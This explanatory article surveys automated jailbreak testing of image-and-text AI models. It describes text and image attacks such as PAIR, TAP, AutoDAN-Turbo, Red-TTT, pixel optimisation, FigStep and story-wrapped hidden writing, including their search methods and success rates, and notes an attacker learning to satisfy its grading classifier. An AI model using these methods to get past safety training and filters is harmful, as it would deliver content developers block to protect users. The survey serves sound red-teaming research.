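# Automated jailbreak testing of image-and-text AI models

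## How an automated jailbreak test works

Companies that offer AI chat models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computer systems. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Developers and outside researchers search for jailbreaks to fix them before other people misuse them. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system in its owner's interest to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's earliest red teaming as mostly manual. Programs can produce far more attacks than people can, and researchers have built many such programs since 2022.

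Most early jailbreak testing programs wrote only text. Many chat models now also accept images, and researchers call these vision-language models. An attacker can split a request between the image and the text, or use the image to change how the model treats the text. In an automated test of these models, one program creates the image and the text, and a second program or model scores the answer, with little or no human help.

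### How an image reaches the language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does all its computation on those lists. An image has no tokens, so the system has to create them. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical design as an encoder, a language model and an interface that joins them. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) calls the interface a connector, the technical report for Moonshot's open model *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls it a projector, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on an open model family from Alibaba, calls it a merger.

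The vision encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches and computes a vector, or list of numbers, that captures what each patch shows. The connector, usually a small neural network, converts these vectors into the format of the language model's own embeddings. In Qwen3-VL it also compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token to save computation. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors go into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", and the model computes its answer from the image and text together. Qwen3-VL, the next version, also takes visual tokens from several of the encoder's layers (successive stages of computation) and feeds them into corresponding layers of the language model.

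In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) train their models on images of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches 14 pixels wide. The resulting 16 by 16 grid gives the language model 256 vision tokens per image. For a later training stage they double the width and height, which gives 1,024 tokens, because reading text and charts takes finer detail. An attack that relies on writing inside a picture likewise works only if the target model receives enough detail to read the writing.

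The design is still changing. Most models start from an encoder already trained for another purpose, such as matching pictures to captions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch along with the language model, and a few models have no separate encoder at all. At equal total training compute, Brown and colleagues found that an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one, while models without an encoder were worse at answering questions about images. These details matter less for jailbreak testing than the basic arrangement, which lets harmful content reach the language model as image embeddings instead of words. Liu and colleagues count this among the new risks that extra encoders bring.

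### Refusal training and filters

One of the two kinds of protection against harmful answers is inside the model. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline requests that the developer's policy forbids. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports the model's safety tests, this works well for openly malicious prompts but can be brittle when users obscure their intent. OpenAI therefore moved to what it calls safe completions, where training rewards an answer for being as helpful as the safety policy permits. A model trained this way may respond to a harmful request with general and harmless information. A test that counts every answer other than a refusal as a successful attack would wrongly count that response as one.

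The other protection is a set of filters, also called classifiers, which are separate models that check the main model's input and output. OpenAI says its ChatGPT image generator has a monitor that checks all text and image input before generation starts, then checks the finished image before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of text filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. These filters also increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse harmless questions slightly more often.

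The first generation of filters checked inputs and outputs separately, which attackers exploited. An answer written in innocent code words looks harmless without the question that set up the code. Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that examines the whole exchange, and successful attacks by human red teamers fell by more than half. The new filter needed 50% more computation, so the company added a lighter first check and now sends only the exchanges it flags to the full filter. The final version adds about 1% to computation.

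Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin for its model Claude Fable 5, so the model's cybersecurity filters deliberately block some requests that are probably fine in order to let fewer dangerous ones through. The company also relies on access controls and on monitoring after the fact.

Readers therefore need to know exactly what a test attacked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests run against the main model without the filters that protect the public product, and the company states that these tests measure only one layer of its defences. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) tests an entire application with its guardrails in place. An attack that succeeds against the model alone might not get past the product's filters. A product's refusal may also come from a filter when the model underneath would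 have answered.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial examples

Prompt injection is a related problem in which a third party tries to take control of an AI agent by planting instructions in material that it reads for the user. For example, a web page that the user asks the agent to summarise might contain instructions to send the user's private files elsewhere. In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker, and the aim is to get content that the developer forbids.

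People use these terms inconsistently. OpenAI calls the web page case indirect prompt injection. It uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override instructions from the system or from an application's developer, which can look a lot like a jailbreak. The US standards agency NIST published a report called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In a January 2024 blog post with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison objected that the report wrongly classed jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. The report's 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) has separate sections on "direct prompting attacks" and indirect prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (2026) lists direct injections, indirect injections and violations of content policy as separate aims for an attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play. A success rate for one of these aims is not an estimate for the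 others. Images can carry both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so it matters who supplied the image and what they wanted from it.

Adversarial examples are an older idea from image classification. An attacker changes a picture slightly, often so little that people do not notice, and the classifier assigns the wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that computer vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs. That attack succeeds once the label is wrong, whereas a jailbreak of a vision-language model has to produce a whole harmful answer. The image used in a jailbreak may look ordinary or openly strange. An attacker can also use the same kind of pixel changes to push a vision-language model towards a forbidden answer.

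### One test, step by step

A test starts with a list of harmful goals. Some systems have a model write them, while others, including *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), take them from a public collection such as HarmBench. This walk-through uses a single goal, G, which is a request that the target's developer trained it to refuse.

The attacker, usually a language model with access to image tools, receives G and proposes an image and a text. The program sends both to the target, the model under test. Suppose the target refuses. The judge then receives G, the attack and the answer, and returns a score. The judge in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is a hard refusal and 10 is a full jailbreak, so this attempt gets a 1.

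The attacker reads the refusal and the score, and tries again with a different image. This time the target replies with general remarks on the topic, and the judge gives it a 4. The attacker keeps the image, rewrites the text and sends a third attempt. The attempts continue until a score passes the threshold the researchers set in advance, or none are left. Then the program records a success or a failure for G and moves on to the next goal.

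A judge can return more than one number. The judge in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* scores each turn of a multi-turn conversation on how far it moved the conversation towards the goal. It also flags conversations that have lost all connection with the goal, which happens easily when an attacker keeps softening its request until nothing harmful remains. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* allows the judge to be a fixed rule or a small classifier instead of a language model, depending on what counts as a failure for the application.

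Liu and colleagues write down the attacker's problem as an optimisation. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\max_{x}\; S_{\text{harm}}(M(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_{\text{tox}}(x) < \epsilon$$

Here *x* is the input (for a vision-language model, an image and a text), *M(x)* is the target's answer, and *S*<sub>harm</sub> measures how harmful that answer is. *S*<sub>tox</sub> measures how harmful the input looks, and ε is the level at which the safety mechanisms would catch the input. The attacker wants the most harmful answer from an input that looks harmless enough to pass. A test program does not have to calculate *S*<sub>tox</sub>, since a refusal or a block shows that an input failed.

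Some tests leave out the revision step. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written against its GPT models, and separately ran attackers that adjust to the target's answers over several turns. The fixed set is easy to repeat on each new model. But because its prompts target earlier models, those models are almost certain to do badly on it, which makes the newer model look better by comparison. Adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target or defence they face, are a harder test than a fixed set.

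### Attack success rate

The standard result of such a test is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of goals with a successful attack}}{\text{number of goals tested}}$$

If the judge counts a success for 130 of 200 goals, the attack success rate (ASR) is 65%. Some papers instead divide successful attempts by all attempts, which can give a very different number. If the program in the same test made 20 attempts at each goal, continuing even after a success, and 200 of the 4,000 attempts succeeded, the rate per attempt would be 5%. Both figures also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets and how often the judge is wrong.

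*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of queries and the amount of time an attack needs, along with attack success rate (ASR), among the measures researchers use for attacks on both language and vision-language models. The query count matters to developers because an attack that needs three queries poses a different problem from one that needs three thousand.

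### Access and the query budget

An attacker's options depend on its access to the target. A black-box attacker sees only the target's answers. *TreeTeaming* (2026), a system that searches for attacks on vision-language models, treats all its targets as black boxes, even those with public weights, to stay closer to real attacks. A white-box attacker also uses the target's weights or its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Gradients are especially useful with images because an attacker can follow them directly by making tiny changes to a pixel's brightness, while a word can only be swapped for another word.

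Gray-box attackers know only some parts of the system. For instance, an attacker might have a copy of the vision encoder but no access to the language model behind it. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but they see value in studying white-box attacks because these show how a system performs in the worst case.

The query budget limits how many times the attacker may query the target for one goal. In *ContextualJailbreak*, each query is one call to the target, but that call can contain several turns of conversation, so two papers with the same budget may allow different amounts of text. Calls to the attacker's own model or to the judge typically don't count toward the budget, although they also cost money.

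An attacker with a limited number of queries has to choose how to use the next one. If one approach has just scored 6 out of 10, the attacker can refine it (exploitation) or try something unrelated that may score 1 or may reveal a new weakness (exploration). An attacker that only exploits can end up with a hundred versions of one attack, and the developer learns about a single flaw. Pure exploration wastes most of the queries on ideas that fail. In 2024, OpenAI reported that automated red teamers often either repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work. It addressed this by training an attacker with one reward for success and another for differing from past attempts.

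### Two meanings of "multimodal reasoning"

Papers in this field use "multimodal reasoning" to mean two different things, sometimes without specifying which. One is the attacker's reasoning about what to try. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, the attacker plans over several turns, choosing text and image operations that work toward its goal. The other is the target's reasoning across the image and the text. Some attacks exploit this by splitting or scrambling a request so that no single part looks harmful, and the target has to put the pieces together before it can answer.

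Such attacks need a capable target. *TreeTeaming* compares several of these attacks and reports large gaps between targets. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could restore scrambled images, while weaker models failed to restore them or to read the text inside. A weak model may therefore get a low ASR on this type of attack only because it failed to understand the request, and a more capable successor with the same safety training could have a higher ASR.

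The extra work can also make the answer worse. Anthropic found that some attacks that break up harmful information or disguise the output lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to as little as 32%. The drop varied a lot between attacks, which the company took as a worrying sign that attackers could find ones that reduce the model's performance less.

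An attack can use one kind of reasoning without the other. SI-Attack, one of the methods in the *TreeTeaming* comparison, shuffles pieces of the image and the text into random order. This takes no planning and leaves the difficult part entirely to the target.

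## Text attackers learn to search, 2022 to 2026

Attackers that combine images and text took most of their search methods from programs that attack with text alone. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for another. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher wrote the questions, and the target was a chatbot built on Gopher. A smaller classifier then marked each reply as offensive or not. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The question writer got no feedback in this first version, so the method relied on asking many questions.

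The researchers then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards for more offensive replies. The success rate rose above 40%, but the model repeatedly exploited one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's writing preserved more variety but lowered the success rate. OpenAI reported a similar trade-off in its own attackers two years later.

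### PAIR: refining a single prompt

In 2023 the best-known automated jailbreak was GCG, a white-box method that uses the target's gradients to choose tokens. It needed around 256,000 queries per goal and produced gibberish, which a filter for improbable text catches easily. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which replaces the gradients with a second language model that reads the target's replies.

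PAIR runs the basic test loop, in which the attacker revises its prompt based on the target's answer and the judge's score. Before writing each new prompt, the attacker must explain what went wrong with the last one. The attacker keeps the full history of the attack, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

PAIR's standard setting runs 30 of these conversations per goal, each at most three prompts long, for a maximum of 90 queries. Chao and colleagues chose short conversations because most successes came on the first or second prompt. Attackers that went past 50 rounds tended to get stuck in loops. PAIR therefore got much of its strength from starting over many times, not only from refining its prompts.

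PAIR's success rates are dated because the models it targeted are several generations old. It succeeded on 88 of 100 goals against the open model Vicuna, 73 against Gemini Pro and 48 against GPT-4, but only 4 against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly counted only 7% of harmless answers as jailbreaks but missed 47% of real jailbreaks, so the true rates may have been higher.

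### TAP: branching and pruning

PAIR follows one line of attack at a time within each conversation. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, in which the attacker writes several versions of each prompt and continues only from the best. TAP has three settings: the branching factor *b* (new versions per prompt), the width *w* (prompts kept after each round) and the depth *d* (maximum number of rounds).

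TAP prunes prompts twice in each round. Before any prompt is sent to the target, an evaluator model deletes those that no longer request what the goal specifies. Attackers that keep softening their requests produce many such prompts. TAP then sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. If no answer scores 10, TAP keeps only the *w* highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

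Here is a small tree for the placeholder goal G, with invented scores, *b* = 3 and *w* = 2.

| Round | Prompts written | Deleted as off-topic | Queries sent | Scores | Prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | C | 2 | A 2, B 5 | A, B |
| 2 | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | A2, B3 | 4 | A1 1, A3 3, B1 6, B2 4 | B1, B2 |
| 3 | three from B1, three from B2 | one from each | 4 | 5, 7, 4, 10 | success |

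The attack succeeds after 10 queries. Without the off-topic check, and with everything else unchanged, the program would have sent all 15 prompts. With no pruning of either kind, every prompt would have had three successors, and the three rounds would have taken 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 queries. The drawback of pruning is that TAP drops the whole A branch after round 2 and never tests whether its weak start was bad luck.

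Mehrotra and colleagues used *b* = 4, *w* = 10 and *d* = 10, which allows up to 340 queries per goal. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 goals and averaged 22.5 queries. Without the off-topic check, it succeeded on 72% and averaged 55.4 queries. The success rate fell because off-topic prompts can fill all ten places at the second cut and push out useful ones. Without branching, the success rate was 48%, even with up to 40 fresh starts per goal. Against Llama 2, TAP succeeded on only 4% of goals, while GCG, which has access to the weights, reached 54%.

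Image-and-text attackers adopted both parts of this design. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* uses a judge to flag conversations that no longer relate to the goal, which serves the same purpose as TAP's off-topic check. Some later attackers replace the fixed cut with Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to a branch it has tried only a few times.

### Archives and strategy libraries

PAIR and TAP stop at the first success, so they give a developer only one working prompt per goal. Those prompts can be very similar. Role-play produced 82 of PAIR's 88 successes against Vicuna. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) made variety part of the search.

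The program fills a grid with ten categories of risk on one axis and ten styles of attack on the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. At each step, the program picks a random prompt from the grid and a different cell to improve, favoring cells that hold weak prompts. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, once for the risk category and once for the style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The program then stores whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer in the cell.

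The judge compares answers instead of scoring them because a fixed scale can't distinguish a prompt that already has the top score from a better one. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether borrowing prompts across cells helps, by running one version that ignored the stored prompts and another that only rewrote prompts within their own cell. Both did worse, so a prompt that works for one kind of harm is evidently a useful starting point for another.

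After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid got unsafe answers from small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% did from two other open models. These figures are not comparable with PAIR's, because they cover only prompts the program itself had selected, whereas PAIR had to succeed on particular goals from a fixed list. The grid was more useful to developers than the success rate, and training a model on its prompts made that model harder to attack in a second run.

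People chose those ten attack styles in advance, but in *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) the program finds its own. The paper defines a strategy as "text information that, when added, leads to a higher jailbreak score", so a program can extract strategies from a log of its own attempts. The program takes two attempts with different scores and asks a language model what the higher-scoring prompt did differently. The model names and briefly defines the difference, and the program stores the name and definition with an example and the size of the improvement.

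The program files each strategy under the reply that the weaker prompt received, converted into an embedding. When the target gives a new reply, the program finds similar stored replies and, among those, picks the strategies that brought the largest improvements. An approach that worked against one kind of refusal is worth trying when that kind comes up again. If the library holds only strategies that work badly in the current situation, the program tells the attacker to avoid them and invent something else.

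AutoDAN-Turbo reached a success rate of 88.5% against a late-2023 version of GPT-4, and 93.4% once the researchers added seven strategies from other people's papers. Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, could not reproduce its results with the official code, and they list a rate of 62% for it against Llama-3-8B. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, measured 27% against the same model family and size, using their own success criterion. *TreeTeaming* still builds on AutoDAN-Turbo's idea of a strategy library, applying it to images and text.

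### Attackers that reason

By 2025, language models had become much better at hard problems when they did more computation before answering. Researchers call this test-time computation, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. Sabbaghi and colleagues used it for jailbreak attacks.

They began with a weakness of PAIR and TAP, which is that two refusals look almost the same to a judge even if one was a much closer call. Their program instead measures how likely the target was to begin its answer by agreeing. If *P* is the prompt and *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*l*</sub> are the tokens of an agreeable opening, the loss is

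$$L(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log \Pr(y_i \mid P, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A lower loss means the target came closer to complying. To compute the loss, the program needs the target's token probabilities, which a black-box attacker doesn't get, but it doesn't need gradients.

The search then revises the attacker's instructions rather than the prompts themselves. The attacker writes 16 prompts from one set of instructions, and the program ranks them by loss. A second model reads some of the ranked prompts and explains why some rank higher, and a third uses that explanation to rewrite the instructions. Eight rewrites become new branches. The program scores each branch by its best prompt, since one success is enough, and keeps the 32 best branches so that it can backtrack when a line of attack stops improving. Fifteen rounds use 240 queries per goal, but they also take about 1,900 passes through the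 target to calculate losses, so the query count greatly understates the work involved.

On 50 goals from HarmBench, the method succeeded on 88% against Llama-3-8B, compared with 76% for TAP and 66% for PAIR. The difference was largest when a weak attacker, Vicuna, wrote the prompts. The new method still reached 64%, while TAP fell to 18% and PAIR to 20%. It also made better use of later rounds. Against Llama 2, 37% of its successes came after the third round, compared with 11% of PAIR's, because PAIR's attacker tends to drift from the goal after a few refusals. An older method that combines a hand-written template with random search beat all three on Llama-3-8B, with 100%.

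Closed models don't reveal the probabilities, so to attack them Sabbaghi and colleagues ran the search on three open models and sent every resulting prompt to the closed one. Reusing an attack on a different target is called transfer. The transferred prompts succeeded on 56% of goals against OpenAI's o1-preview and 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now far out of date. Sending only the most promising prompt from one open model succeeded on at most 14% and 4% of goals, respectively, so much of the success came from having many attempts.

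In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instead used no search program. They gave four reasoning models, which write private reasoning before they answer, a harmful goal and general advice on persuasion. Each model then had ten turns of ordinary conversation with a target. Unlike PAIR's targets, these received the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with harmless talk and escalate. The study used nine targets and 70 goals. Three judge models rated each answer from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

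The study, published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, became known for a success rate of 97.14%. This is the share of goals (68 of 70) that worked for at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target, not the chance that a given attacker succeeds against a given target. For individual targets, the rate pooled over all four attackers ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 61.43%. The conversations clearly mattered, because when the researchers asked for the harmful content directly, no target gave a top-rated answer to more than 4.28% of the goals.

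It's less clear that the models' reasoning made the attacks work, because Hagendorff and colleagues did not test an attacker without reasoning for comparison, and the persuasion they observed mostly followed the advice in the instructions. One of the four reasoning models, Qwen3 235B, succeeded against at least one target on only 12.86% of goals. It kept revealing its tactics to the target and sometimes lost track of its role as the attacker. The study does establish that by 2025 a person could run an effective multi-turn attack with a page of instructions and no special software.

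### Learning during the attack

In all these searches, the attacker's weights stay the same throughout an attack. Information about the target has to fit in the attacker's context, and the program either discards it or stores it as text. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues introduced Red-TTT, which trains the attacker during the attack. For each goal, it adds a small set of trainable weights to the same starting attacker. In each round, the attacker writes eight prompts, and the program scores the target's answers and adjusts the added weights before the next round. After 15 rounds, or 120 prompts, the program resets the added weights and moves on to the next goal.

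The score combines a classifier's estimate of whether the answer fulfils the goal with a rating of how specific and convincing the answer is, plus a small bonus for longer answers that aren't refusals. The attacker can therefore learn from a round in which all eight prompts fail, which it couldn't do if the score recorded only success or failure. A prompt that shares too few words with the goal loses credit for how specific its answer is.

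The update also takes account of the fact that one success is enough. GRPO, a common training method, encourages every attempt that scores above the group's average. Red-TTT gives attempt *i*, with score *r*<sub>*i*</sub> in a group of *n*, the weight

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\beta r_j}} - \frac{1}{n}$$

and makes attempts with a positive weight more likely. The value of β rises from 1/3 in the first round to 5 in the last. Suppose four prompts score 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.5. In the first round their weights are about −0.05, −0.03, +0.02 and +0.06, so the two better prompts both get some encouragement. In the last round the prompt that scored 1.0 gets −0.17 and the best one +0.67. The attacker thus explores several promising directions early on and ends up committed to one. The program also brings back the best prompts from two earlier rounds in each update, so that the attacker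 doesn't lose them.

Hu and colleagues compared Red-TTT with Best-of-N sampling, in which the unchanged attacker also writes 120 prompts and a goal counts as a success if any of them works. They tested three kinds of attacker against four targets, including the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The average ASR was 55.9% with Best-of-N and 72.4% with Red-TTT, which scored 9 to 23 percentage points higher in all twelve combinations of attacker and target.

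PAIR and TAP did worse than Best-of-N sampling in all twelve cases, often by a wide margin. Against Llama-3-8B they averaged 13% and 8.5%, far below the 66% and 76% that Sabbaghi and colleagues had measured with a larger attacker. The attacker here had 7 billion parameters and may be too weak to learn much from reading its own failures. PAIR also searches with a different judge from the one that graded the final results, while Red-TTT trains on the same classifier that grades it.

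Hu and colleagues also had a Gemini model regrade the main results for the simplest of the three attackers. Red-TTT still beat Best-of-N on every target, but its average lead shrank from 19 points to 9, and to 7.5 under a stricter standard. Its success rate against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b dropped from 47.5% to 7.5%. Part of what the attacker had learned was how to satisfy the original classifier. Hu and colleagues claim that regrading lowers only the absolute rates and not the effect, but the smaller lead contradicts this.

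The budget of 120 doesn't count every call to the target, since Red-TTT also uses the target to rate how specific and convincing each answer was. A company watching its traffic would see those extra calls. The gain also depends on getting several details right at once. On Llama-3-8B, ordinary GRPO weights lowered the rate from 66% to 50%, and leaving out the earlier prompts lowered it to 46%, compared with 49% for Best-of-N.

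Hu and colleagues put three input filters in front of Llama-3-8B, one at a time, and let the attacker train against the filtered system. Each filter cut the success rate of both methods by 14 to 19 points, but Red-TTT still led by about 13 points.

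## Hand-made image attacks and how they aged, 2023 to 2026

For the first image attacks, researchers thought of one way to misuse an image, and a program applied it to every harmful goal on a list. These attacks had no search like TAP's and no strategy library like AutoDAN-Turbo's. Two families appeared in 2023. Pixel attacks use the model's gradients to find many small changes to a picture. Visible attacks put all or part of the forbidden request into a picture, in a form that a person could read or recognise.

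### Pixel attacks

White-box pixel attacks often reuse methods developed against image classifiers and object detectors, according to *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025). In an early example described by Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues optimised the pixels of a panda photo to draw out derogatory text. They then gave the altered photo, along with harmful questions, to three open models, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA.

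The attacker starts with an ordinary picture *x* and a set of harmful prompts *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>*N*</sub>, each paired with an answer *y*<sub>*n*</sub> that the attacker would like to get. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to give those answers when it sees the picture:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \Pr(y_n \mid q_n, x)$$

The program uses the gradient of this loss to change all the pixels at once. The common method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

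$$x \leftarrow \Pi\big(x - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\big)$$

Each pixel value moves by a small amount α in whichever direction lowers the loss. The function Π then pulls any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. Pixel values usually have 256 levels, so a limit of 16/255 allows a change of up to 16 levels. A higher limit makes the attack easier but also more visible. Because the same picture has to work for all *N* prompts, the attacker can usually reuse it with new requests.

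Optimizing an attack image with gradients requires the target model's weights. Without them, a tester has to build the image on an open model and hope that it transfers. Testers had some reason to expect that it would, because GCG's text attacks had transferred from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 2, and altered images often fool more than one image classifier. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*.

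Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 of the models one at a time. Every picture jailbroke the model it was built on in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. The pictures had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or the same language model. They then built pictures against groups of eight models at once, which took about as many steps as attacking a single model. Each of these pictures worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it.

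Attack pictures did transfer between near copies of a model. In one test, four models started from identical weights and differed only in some of their training data. A picture built on the first raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the first model. But a picture built on a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes. Attacking eight near copies together gave strong transfer to most of the remaining ones, but people attacking a closed commercial model don't have eight near copies of it.

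Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to achieve transfer despite serious effort, but they don't claim it is impossible. Most of their models also came from a single research suite. Still, pixel attacks seemed unlikely to work for a tester without the target's weights. Visible attacks need only black-box access. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) chose them for *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* because most of the leading models were closed.

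Pixel attacks still work on small open models. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, replaced the fixed limit on each pixel with a penalty for departing from the original picture. If *x* is the original, *x′* the altered version and *D* the number of pixel values, their program minimises

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(x'_i - x_i)^2 + c \, L(x')$$

where *c* sets how much the attack matters relative to the picture's appearance. They ran 5,000 steps against BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, with 66 derogatory sentences as the desired answers. An automatic detector of toxic language flagged 69.2% of BLIP-2's answers, compared with 33.7% for the unaltered picture and 64.0% for the best ordinary pixel attack. On MiniGPT-4 the share rose from 28.0% to 66.4%.

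Those figures measure offensive language, not success at harmful goals. A separate test, closer to a jailbreak test, used 150 questions about transport, with GPT-5 as the judge. Harmful answers rose from 30% to 75% on BLIP-2 and from 47% to 85% on MiniGPT-4. Florida International University (FIU, 2026), where both researchers work, publicised the results in June 2026 as a warning to small businesses that use lightly protected models. But BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 are research models from 2023, and their scores with a clean picture show that they didn't refuse much to begin with.

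Mia and Amini also call their changes imperceptible, but their own measurements contradict this. Their picture scored 0.47 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. An ordinary attack with a limit of 16 levels altered the picture less, scoring 0.60.

### Writing and pictures that carry the request

In the best-known visible attack, *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023), the attacker writes the forbidden request inside a picture and adds a harmless text prompt telling the model to work from the picture. Making the pictures for 50 questions takes about a second. Gong and colleagues tested six open models on SafeBench, their own set of 500 questions on ten topics, with five tries per question. People read all the answers. FigStep succeeded on 82.5% of questions on average, compared with 44.8% for asking directly.

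The clearest evidence that the picture itself mattered is a smaller test on 50 questions, in which the researchers also gave the models the same words entirely as text. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 answered 30% of the text versions and 90% of the FigStep versions. LLaVA-1.5 answered 60% and 92%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a larger test set, *MM-SafetyBench*, with 1,680 questions in 13 categories. They removed the key phrase from each question and supplied it in three kinds of image: a generated picture of the thing, the phrase written out, or both together. This gave 5,040 image-text pairs. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, the average success rate was 41% with text alone, 45% with the generated picture, 72% with the writing and 72% with both, so nearly all the gain came from the writing. Rates varied widely by category. The model already answered more than 90% of the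 financial advice questions without any image, while for illegal activity, the writing raised the rate from 5% to 79%.

*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced HADES, an attack that combined the two families. HADES writes the harmful keyword in a picture instead of the text prompt and adds a generated picture of a related scene. A language model revises the instructions for that scene over up to five rounds, using a score for how harmful the result looks, much as PAIR revises a text prompt. On open models, HADES also adds a third image strip, optimised with gradients. Against LLaVA-1.5, the full attack succeeded on 90.3% of 750 harmful instructions, compared with 78.5% without the gradient strip. On closed models, HADES used only the two visible parts and succeeded 71.6% of the time against Gemini Pro Vision and 15.1% against GPT-4V.

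### Why refusals learned from text may not carry over

Developers built many early vision-language models by attaching a vision encoder to a language model that had already learned to refuse harmful text. They then trained the combined model to describe pictures and answer questions about them. If that training included no harmful pictures, the model learned to interpret images without learning to refuse harmful requests made through them.

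Gong and colleagues found some support for this when they compared the internal vectors that harmful and harmless requests produced. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the two kinds of request formed separate groups when they were given as text but overlapped when the same requests were given as pictures. CogVLM didn't separate them in either form.

Li and colleagues found that adding a blank image to a harmful text request raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers from 26% to 54%, and Gemini Pro Vision's from 0% to 23%. GPT-4V's rate fell slightly, from 4.8% to 3.9%. A blank image has no harmful content, so a failure to recognise such content can't explain the increases. Li and colleagues suspect that training on images makes the language model less likely to refuse. With a harmful picture attached, MiniGPT-4, whose language model is left unchanged during that training, gave harmful answers to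 23% of requests. MiniGPT-v2, which adjusts the same language model during training, gave them to 44%. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### How fixed attacks aged

Early visible attacks showed the model openly harmful content, which became a weakness as models got better at reading images. Wang and colleagues blame that exposure for the failure of older attacks on GPT-4o. They also found that the neutral text in those attacks often led to warnings or ethical advice even when the model didn't refuse. Their attack, MML, disguises the writing in the image, asks the model to restore it before answering, and wraps the task in a fictional story.

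MML succeeded on 97.8% of the SafeBench questions against GPT-4o, compared with 33% for FigStep. In a breakdown on GPT-4o, the story alone raised the success rate from 34% to 90%, while the disguise alone raised it to 75%. Much of MML's success therefore came from the story, an old text method, even though MML is known as an image attack.

*TreeTeaming* ran these attacks on 12 models for comparison with its own search method. The table shows five of them. Each attack got five tries per test case, and one harmful answer counted as a success. Each attack came with its own test cases, so it's safer to compare models along a row than attacks down a column.

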